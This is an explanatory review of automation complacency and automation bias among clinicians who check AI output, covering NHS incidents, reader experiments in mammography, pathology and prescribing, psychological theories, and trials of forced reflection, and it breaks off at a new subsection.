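# Countering complacency when clinicians and staff work with AI tools

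## What complacency with AI tools is, and what is proposed against it

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system too little because it usually works. It has become a practical concern in health care as AI tools have begun to read scans, summarise letters, write up consultations and suggest diagnoses, usually on the condition that a person reviews the output for mistakes before anyone acts on it. When mistakes are rare, most of the output is fine, and reviewers tend to check it less carefully. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Researchers and safety bodies have proposed measures against complacency, including making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's and auditing the tool's output at regular intervals.

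A case from London shows how such a review can fail. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the AI summary in his record described chest pain from likely angina, added type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses, and placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The reviewer was a medical summariser, a non-clinical member of the practice's staff. According to an NHS representative, the summariser had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The error was discovered when a nurse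 questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

By that account, the summariser did review the record, so complacency in the strict sense was not the cause. Still, a record containing an invented hospital went through because one person saved the wrong version, which shows how much can depend on the review.

Most errors are harder to see than that one. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has collected mistakes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one case in which a patient was told of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, after the scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". The resulting note looks normal at a glance, and nobody knows how often clinicians sign off notes like it. England's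 Health Services Safety Investigations Body has opened an investigation into these tools. Its outline, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, warns that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may be too immature to pick up emerging risks. Estimates of the size of the problem therefore come mainly from experiments.

### Too little checking and too much weight

Automation complacency is a lapse of attention in which a person does not look hard enough at the evidence behind an AI tool's output. It differs from automation bias, an error of judgment in which the person gives the output more weight than the other evidence warrants. For example, a radiologist who glances at a scan that the AI has marked normal and moves on is complacent, while one who studies the scan, sees a shadow and dismisses it because the AI marked nothing shows bias. The distinction matters for choosing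 a remedy, because a compulsory pause over the image might help the first radiologist but not the second, who has already studied it.

In practice, the terms "automation bias" and "complacency" overlap. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes automation bias as accepting the system's guidance and no longer searching for confirmatory evidence, which sounds like complacency, or checking too little. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. The paper describes complacency as missing errors, which is most likely when the system has been generally reliable, the user has several tasks at once and the shift is nearly over. Yet its summary table defines complacency as giving predictions more weight than they deserve, which is the usual definition of automation bias. So a study with "automation bias"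 in its title may have measured either. Many such studies record only whether the final answer was wrong, which doesn't show whether the reader failed to check the case or checked it and deferred to the system.

The resulting mistakes are called commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong AI advice, for example recalling a healthy woman because the AI flagged her mammogram. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a study of AI agents and not of clinicians, traces the two terms to earlier work on automation by Mosier and colleagues. It defines a commission error more narrowly, as abandoning a correct judgment for a wrong automated cue. Which definition is used can change a result by a factor of eight, as the lung pathology trial below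 shows.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Underreliance gets less attention, perhaps because there is no faulty AI output to blame, but the patient still ends up with the wrong diagnosis. A countermeasure that makes clinicians more suspicious of every output will probably reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a trial that counts only accepted errors can make a harmful countermeasure look successful.

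### The mammography experiment of 2023

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports much starker overreliance. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They showed a suggested category beside each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

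| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Suggested categories that were too high influenced inexperienced radiologists the most. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0 in these cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

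These numbers do not transfer directly to a clinic. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Ten correct suggestions are also a poor substitute for months of reliable use, so the experiment is better evidence of deference to a suggestion than of vigilance declining over time. The table compares mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, not reading with AI and reading without it, so each fall combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, grades simulated reading experiments as a "signal", useful for generating hypotheses, and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

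Later studies have found an effect in the same direction but agree less about the role of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers rated 20 brain scans both with and without AI, a comparison the mammography experiment lacked. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group is too little evidence to settle whether long experience protects a reader fully or only in part.

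The evidence above concerns cases where the AI asserted something false. A newer mammography study looked at cancers the AI had missed, where the danger is an omission error. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also fixated less and looked for a shorter time on these cases, which is closer to a direct observation of complacency than any count of wrong answers.

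### Two counts from one trial

How common overreliance appears to be depends heavily on which cases a researcher counts and which total they divide by. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a hospital in Guangzhou in enough detail to calculate the rate in several ways. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI model's prediction on display and once without it. The trial used a crossover design, in which each pathologist served as their own comparison, and the order of the two conditions was random for each. It produced 5,264 pairs of readings. With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%.

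The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Here is what the pathologists did with those 120:

- In 26 they gave the correct diagnosis anyway.
- In 93 their diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. For 81 of these, the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the AI. For the other 12, the unaided diagnosis had been right.
- In the one remaining reading, the diagnosis was wrong in some other way.

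Human review missed 93 of the AI's 120 errors (77.5%). The trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, that a pathologist who was right without the AI was wrong with it, was met in 12 of all 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators and use different definitions of a commission error. The broad definition covers the 93 cases, and the narrow definition covers the 12.

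The 77.5% is the right figure for judging human review as a safeguard. In this trial, pathologists' review stopped about one AI error in five, which matters to any hospital that defends a tool on the grounds that a pathologist checks every case. The figure is a poor measure of harm, because most of the 93 diagnoses would apparently have been wrong anyway. Some of these errors may not reflect complacency or bias, since a pathologist could have studied the slide carefully and been misled by the same features as the model.

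The 0.2% is better for deciding whether the tool did more good than harm where it was tested. It clearly did, since 477 readings (9.1%) went from wrong without the AI to right with it, while 32 (0.6%) went from right to wrong for any reason. But the 0.2% depends on the model's accuracy as much as on the pathologists' behaviour, so a low harm rate is not evidence of vigilance. It is the product of how often the model's prediction was wrong (2.3%) and how often a wrong prediction overturned a correct reading (10%). If the same model met unfamiliar slides and erred in 20% of cases, and the pathologists behaved no differently, the harm rate would be 2%.

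A third count, which follows the narrow definition most closely, is how often pathologists who had been right without the AI went along with it when it was wrong. The exact rate cannot be calculated from the published totals, but the pathologists can have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so the 12 losses amount to at least three in ten.

All these percentages are based on few cases, because eight pathologists read the same ones and the 120 wrong predictions correspond to about 15 misjudged cases at a single hospital. The "unaided" diagnosis comes from a separate reading four weeks before or after the one with AI, so some changes in diagnosis may reflect pathologists disagreeing with themselves rather than the AI's influence. The trial's counts also do not measure how carefully pathologists checked the AI. Median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds with the AI, which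 could reflect efficiency, less scrutiny or both.

The same totals also include a good deal of underreliance. At 91.7% accuracy, roughly 440 of the assisted diagnoses were wrong, and the tool's prediction was wrong in only 94 of those cases. In the other 340 or so, the pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis even though the right one was on the screen. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more wrong diagnoses in this trial than accepting bad advice did, which is a reason to be wary of any measure that works by lowering trust in all of the tool's advice.

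### The proposed measures

To counter complacency, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. The patient-safety organisation ECRI recommends training clinicians and staff and routinely auditing the AI's performance, according to Electronic Health Reporter. Sánchez says well-calibrated clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system, and wants institutions to measure performance both with and without the AI. Regular work without the tool is also meant to prevent deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability after long reliance. A colonoscopy study has found an early sign of this.

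| Measure | What it asks the clinician or institution to do |
|---|---|
| Forced reflection (cognitive forcing) | The clinician completes a required step, such as a delay, a question or a first judgment, before accepting the AI's answer. |
| Order of work | The clinician records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer (AI-second order) instead of after (AI-first order). |
| Warnings and confidence signals | The institution or vendor adds reminders that the tool can err, or marks how likely each output is to be right. |
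| Training | Clinicians and staff learn how the tool fails and practise recognising its errors. |
| Accountability | The clinician answers for the final decision and may have to justify it. |
| Auditing | The institution regularly checks samples of AI output and of the human review, sometimes with planted errors, which are deliberate mistakes that test whether reviewers notice. |
| Unaided practice | The clinician does some of the work without the AI, to keep or measure skill. |

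## Theory: why people stop checking and when more checking helps

Each measure in the table above is based on an explanation of why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers are too busy to look properly, a hospital should free up their time. If they accept the AI's answer by reflex, it should make them stop and think. If they have decided, perhaps sensibly, that checking takes more effort than it is worth, the hospital has to make checking easier or make errors matter more to them. Psychologists explain these cases with theories of attention, of fast and slow thinking, and of how people weigh effort against benefit, respectively. The evidence does not single out one theory, and all three may apply to the same clinician on the same day.

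Whether more checking is good for patients depends on how often the AI is right. A short calculation shows that more checking is not always good for them.

### Attention and competing tasks

The attention account comes from aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system for failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in the automation's reliability. They detected failures less well when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

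Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A system that has worked well for weeks is an obvious one to watch less closely. They found that both experts and novices are affected, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

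If clinicians miss AI errors because other work draws their attention away, the most promising remedy is to remove that competing work, for example by giving them protected time to review AI output. Reminding them that the tool can err should do little, because they already know it can.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how users come to check less. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it a little more and puts less effort into cross-checking. Because the aid is usually right, checking less usually does no harm, which encourages the user to check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and in their experiment with 88 engineering students, one failure changed behaviour more than a run of successes did. This may not help much in a clinic, because a tool that errs in one case in fifty gives its users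 few failures to learn from. Users also learn only from the errors they notice, and they mistake the others for successes.

Deliberately exposing trainees to failures is one way to counter this, but it may work only for the kind of failure they experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that people who had experienced missed alarms in training later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors.

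### The prescribing experiment

Competing tasks do not fully explain why people stop checking, because people also defer to automation when they have only one task. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine vignettes using simulated prescribing software. Each vignette listed several medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal and five as serious.

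In three vignettes the software gave no alerts. In three it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the other three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the software.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | Students left out the safe medicine (commission error) |
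|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped greatly, since students working alone missed about half of the dangers. Wrong alerts raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9. The rise in commission errors is striking because students could have checked the drug reference with one click and seen that the medicine was safe.

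Long experience of a reliable system can't explain this result, because half of the vignettes with alerts had wrong ones. The students may have relied on the alerts because the researchers had described the software as accurate. Workload didn't seem to matter either. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some vignettes with a dose calculation and gave others 17 pieces of clinical information instead of 6, and neither change affected the students' reliance on the alerts.

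That null result should be read with some caution, though, because the longer vignettes were apparently not much harder. Students without alerts missed about as many dangers in them as in the short ones. Half-finished orders also stayed on the screen during an interruption, so they were easy to resume. Working on a ward at night is more demanding. The students had little experience of prescribing, the patients were fictional and the software was a simple alert system, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a qualified doctor would defer to a modern AI tool.

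Lyell and colleagues wrote that attempts to counter automation bias, including exposure to failures, training about the bias and prompts to verify, had so far had "little success". Their conclusion dates from 2017 and draws mostly on research outside medicine, but it is a good reason not to assume that a measure works because it sounds sensible.

### Looking but not seeing

One reason for the poor record may be that people can look at contrary evidence and still make the error. Manzey and colleagues found this in an experiment with 56 engineering students who supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. Most had an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Instrument readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student had looked at.

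When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped some of the readings needed to expose the mistake, and the other 11 had opened them all.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. This suggests that the students who missed it kept up the routine of checking but no longer took in what they saw, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing." In the follow-up experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked students what they had read. The results pointed to three sources of commission errors: some people check too little, some see the contradiction and dismiss it, and some look without registering it.

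This is a problem for any measure that only makes people perform the steps of checking. A hospital that logs whether clinicians open the scan before signing the report would have counted those 11 students as diligent, and a compulsory tick-box would probably have missed them too. Planted errors are a better test because a reviewer has to register what is on the screen to catch one.

### Fast and slow thinking

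Forced reflection has a different rationale, which comes from dual process theory. The theory goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman and divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and it relies on shortcuts. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, and it can overrule System 1 when something triggers it. One shortcut, "the computer is usually right", works well most of the time. Forced reflection is supposed to interrupt that shortcut and engage System 2.

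This account differs from others in predicting that an interruption can help even if it adds no information and removes no other work. It is less useful for predicting whether the extra thinking will improve the answer. A clinician who thinks harder may reject a right answer as well as a wrong one, and in an early trial with lay participants, forced reflection reduced acceptance of both.

The theory also suggests that time pressure should make reliance on AI worse, because slow thinking takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI model's prediction. They worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The researchers counted an estimate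 as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

The paper's headline automation bias rate of 7% is 38 cases out of all 560 AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. Wrong advice must have overturned more than 7% of the correct first judgments it was given on, because there were fewer than 560 such cases. As in the Guangzhou lung trial, the experts in some of the 38 cases may have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

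The AI also helped. It led an expert to correct a wrong judgment in 29 cases, and the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had its help. At the 25% threshold, however, experts who abandoned their first judgment to follow the AI introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

Time pressure did not change how often the harmful switches happened, which was in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers report this difference only as a description, and it could easily be chance because each average covers just 19 cases and the individual errors varied widely.

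Their measure of reliance, which runs from 0 (ignoring the AI's number) to 1 (adopting it completely), provides firmer evidence. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a small but statistically significant increase. Hurried experts relied on the AI somewhat more, as the theory suggests, but this did not produce more wrong switches. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown on each image is unlike the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

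The pathology study also gives a reason to doubt that slow thinking is always safer. Pathologists recognise patterns quickly because they have seen thousands of slides, and that intuition is valuable, though fallible. More experienced participants in the study relied less on the AI. Having them deliberate for longer may add little, but it might help a trainee a lot.

### Checking has a cost

People do sometimes check what an AI suggests. Hardly anyone sends an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss without reading it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue from examples like this that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. On this cost-benefit account, people weigh the effort of doing the task or verifying the answer against the benefit of being right.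 If verifying takes as much work as doing the whole task, many will accept the AI's suggestion.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was usually the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

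- **Harder tasks.** Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest ones, where tracing a route from scratch took the most work.
- **Harder explanations.** Some participants got the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of as a highlighted line. The written directions were no better than no explanation at all.
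- **Obvious errors.** In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance among the 15 people who saw this version was zero.
- **Higher stakes.** When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong answers.
- **What people would pay.** Participants chose between mazes with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and mazes that came with an explanation, for less. They gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

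These results fit the account well, and they suggest that hospitals could help by making the AI's work quick to verify. For example, an AI scribe could link each sentence of its note to the matching moment in the recording. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. When an AI highlights a suspicious patch on a chest X-ray, the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a tumour. The explanations in the mazes were also perfect by design, and no patient stood to be harmed.

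The value of a check also depends on how likely it is to find an error. If a tool improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, its error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the same check is worth only a quarter as much. Checking less is then a reasonable response to a better tool, at least up to a point. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this further implication, since they kept the AI's accuracy at 80% almost throughout.

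A doctor who skips a two-minute check saves two minutes, but the patient bears most of the risk. So the amount of checking that makes sense to a busy doctor can be too little for the patient, even if nobody is careless or confused. Accountability is meant to reduce this mismatch by making the doctor bear more of the consequences of a missed error.

One weakness of the account is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forced reflection works by making it take more effort to rely on the AI, which may be true but is hard to tell apart from the claim that it activates System 2. The account also has trouble explaining the 11 students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis, since they made the effort to check and gained nothing. One could reply that concentrating takes much more effort than clicking, so the students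 saved effort by not concentrating, but this makes the account very similar to the one based on attention.

### When more checking lowers accuracy

Suppose that a measure does make clinicians check more. Whether they then get more cases right depends on three numbers: the probability *a* that the AI is right, the share *c* of its errors that the clinician corrects, and the share *w* of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. The final accuracy is

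*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers cases where the AI was right and the clinician kept its answer, and the second covers cases where the AI was wrong and the clinician corrected it.

Take a measure that doubles the share of errors corrected, from 30% to 60%, and raises wrong overrides from 1% to 3%. These figures are invented for illustration, but most people would call such a measure a success. Here is what it does to 1,000 cases:

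| | AI right in 80% of cases | AI right in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 200 | 50 |
| Additional errors corrected | 60 | 15 |
| Additional correct outputs overridden | 16 | 19 |
| Accuracy before the measure | 85.2% | 95.55% |
| Accuracy after the measure | 89.6% | 95.15% |
| Change | +4.4 points | −0.4 points |

With the more accurate AI, the measure does harm. The AI makes only 50 errors and gives 950 correct outputs, so a small rise in the rate of wrong overrides outweighs a large rise in the rate of corrections. The measure breaks even when the AI is 93.75% accurate. Above that, clinicians get more cases wrong than before, even though they catch twice as many of the AI's mistakes.

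The formula also helps interpret real results. *Automation*, a report on experiments with decision aids, describes an aid that was right on 88% of events. People who used it scored 88.67%, and people who worked without it scored 83.68%. The users' score is close to the aid's own accuracy, which is what the formula gives if users never check anything, though other combinations of corrections and wrong overrides would produce the same total. On the six events where the aid was wrong, people working without it were right 97% of the time. If users of the aid had corrected its errors that often and overridden nothing else, they would have scored 99.6%.

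The opposite was true in the Guangzhou lung trial, where pathologists lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct predictions than by accepting its wrong ones. Accepting every correct prediction would have raised their accuracy by about 6.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for catching every error.

The calculation assumes that *c* and *w* don't depend on the AI's accuracy, but both the attention and the cost-benefit accounts imply that people check less as a tool gets better. It also leaves out the time that checking takes from other patients. A hospital that takes its figure for *a* from the vendor's brochure may misjudge which side of the break-even point it is on, because a tool that is right in 95% of cases where its developers tested it may do worse on a different scanner or a different population.

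The most important assumption is that all errors count equally. With the 95% AI, the measure corrects 15 more errors and creates 19 new ones, so it becomes worthwhile once an uncorrected AI error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong override. With the 80% AI, the measure stops being worthwhile only if a wrong override is more than 3.75 times as harmful as an uncorrected error.

Which of the two is worse depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that in cancer screening a needless recall does one unit of harm and a missed cancer does ten. If the 15 additional corrections all catch cancers that the AI missed and the 19 additional overrides all lead to needless recalls, the measure prevents 150 units of harm and causes 19. If the corrections all reverse false alarms and the overrides all dismiss real cancers, it prevents 15 and causes 190. A measure with the same *c* and *w* can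 therefore do net good or net harm, so a trial needs to report the direction of the errors as well as their number.

Checking more only where the AI is likely to be wrong is a better option, which a single average for *a* also hides. Suppose the 95%-accurate AI is right in 80% of the hardest fifth of cases and in 98.75% of the rest. The measure still lowers accuracy by 0.4 points if it is applied to every case, but raises accuracy by almost 0.9 points if it is applied only to the hardest fifth. To get this gain, clinicians need a signal that reliably identifies the hard cases, and they have to respond to it.

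## Experiments on forced reflection

Forced reflection was introduced in medicine to counter doctors' own snap judgments, before there was much AI advice to check. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies", deliberate steps that make a doctor reconsider a diagnosis that came to mind too easily. In a diagnostic time-out, for example, the doctor stops before settling on a diagnosis and asks what else it could be. A diagnostic checklist puts such questions in writing. Researchers who study AI advice later borrowed the method and its rationale in dual process theory, so the older medical trials are relevant even though they involved no AI.

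### Time-outs and checklists before AI

One common diagnostic mistake is to stop searching after the first finding, as when a doctor sees one fracture on a hand X-ray and overlooks another. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested whether teaching students to guard against such mistakes would prevent them. Of 191 final-year medical students on an emergency medicine rotation, 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on forcing strategies and 46 did not. About three weeks later, the students diagnosed six cases on a computer, including some with a second diagnosis that was easy to miss. The seminar made almost no difference, with 52% of the trained students identifying the second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the others.

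The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random. More importantly, the test did not require students to use what they had learned, so the study is evidence about training rather than about a mandatory step for doctors.

O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, made reflection compulsory. They randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten vignettes online, with or without a checklist called SLOW. Before moving on from each vignette, the checklist group had to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. The vignettes were designed to trigger particular biases and did so, with the checklist group solving 2.8 of the ten on average and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers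 with the checklist to 0.45 more, so any benefit is probably less than half a case in ten.

About three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 participants instead of the planned 168. The checklist did little to slow people down. Those who used it took about 25 minutes over the ten cases and the others took about 23, a difference that could easily be chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether participants had clicked through the prompts. Yet in separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and felt that it made them more thoughtful, which is a reason not to judge such measures by how users feel about them.

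*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed results from other trials before AI. Encouraging residents, who are doctors in specialty training, to slow down made them spend longer on each case without making them more accurate. A mnemonic checklist did improve medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios. In one experiment, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may only help people who already know enough. Surgical checklists have a much better record, with fewer complications and deaths, but they mostly confirm that a team has carried out known steps and don't require a surgeon to rethink a judgment.

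### Three ways to make AI users think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forced reflection with AI advice. Their 199 participants were US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. It was right about the ingredient to remove in 75% of the questions. In the rest, it suggested replacing a harmless ingredient instead of the main source of carbohydrate.

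Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons at once, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others had no AI. The researchers compared these with three forced-reflection designs:

- In the *wait* design, the words "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion and reasons appeared. The researchers hoped that people would think of an answer in the meantime and test the AI's reasons against it.
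- In the *on demand* design, the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it. Someone who has asked for advice may read it with more care.
- In the *update* design, participants recorded an answer without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. A disagreement was supposed to make them curious about the AI's reasons.

Each participant worked through two blocks of questions with a different design in each, and the AI was wrong three times per block.

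| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed (overreliance) | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people working without the AI still did much better on the same questions. The gain was also less clear for the complete decision, which included both the ingredient and its replacement. Overreliance there fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance, although the share of fully correct decisions rose significantly, from 3% to 9%.

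The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for a first judgment over making them wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues also tried three exploratory designs but left the results out of the paper.

### The cost when the AI is right

Forced reflection helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but the overall score barely changed, probably because people also rejected more of the AI's correct advice.

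Buçinca and colleagues give no separate score for the questions where the AI was right, but it can be worked out roughly from the others. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so if *r* is the share of those on which people chose the right ingredient, the scores with the AI shown at once give

0.75*r* + 0.25 × 8% = 56%

and *r* is 72%. With forced reflection the same calculation gives 67%. People therefore gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

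The estimated 5-point loss is uncertain, since the published averages have standard errors of two or three points, so the real loss could be close to zero. If the estimate is right, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 79%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same effects would lower accuracy by almost four points, though clinicians may behave differently with a better tool.

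In the *on demand* design, for example, this loss can arise because a person who never clicks the button avoids bad advice but also misses good advice.

### Who benefits and who puts up with it

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forced reflection helps some people more than others. They measured need for cognition, a person's inclination toward effortful thinking, with four questionnaire items and split participants into high and low halves.

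| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on the wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
| Right ingredient removed | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

The figures before each arrow are for the AI shown at once, and those after it are for forced reflection. The high group gained more on every row, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that forced reflection could widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't. However, the evidence that the high group benefits more is weaker than this pattern suggests. Both groups got significantly better at choosing the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group, and a result that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.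 The low group's lower overreliance at the start doesn't show vigilance either, because these participants more often picked some other wrong ingredient.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition also benefited more from AI explanations that came without a recommendation. If the same holds in hospitals, a compulsory pause would help least with the staff who are least inclined to check the AI's output.

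The high group gained the most from forced reflection but also liked it the least. On five-point scales, their trust in the AI was 3.89 when they saw its advice at once and 3.56 with forced reflection, and their wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The low group's ratings hardly changed. Participants overall found the forced designs more complex but not significantly less trustworthy or appealing.

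Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability, based largely on correlations. Participants did best on the AI's errors when they trusted and liked the system least. Part of this pattern may be unrelated to the designs, because a trusting person will probably rate any system highly and follow more of its bad advice. Still, a hospital that introduces an irritating step has to plan for staff finding ways around it.

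In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals in health care and law may accept more friction than online workers because the stakes are high, though this is an expectation rather than a finding. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to LLMs, cites work suggesting that forced reflection can worsen automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who come to ignore prompts because they see so many.

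Buçinca and colleagues propose using forced reflection only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would also spare staff much of the irritation, but like any targeted checking, it needs a reliable way to identify those cases.

### Later experiments

#### Biased advice

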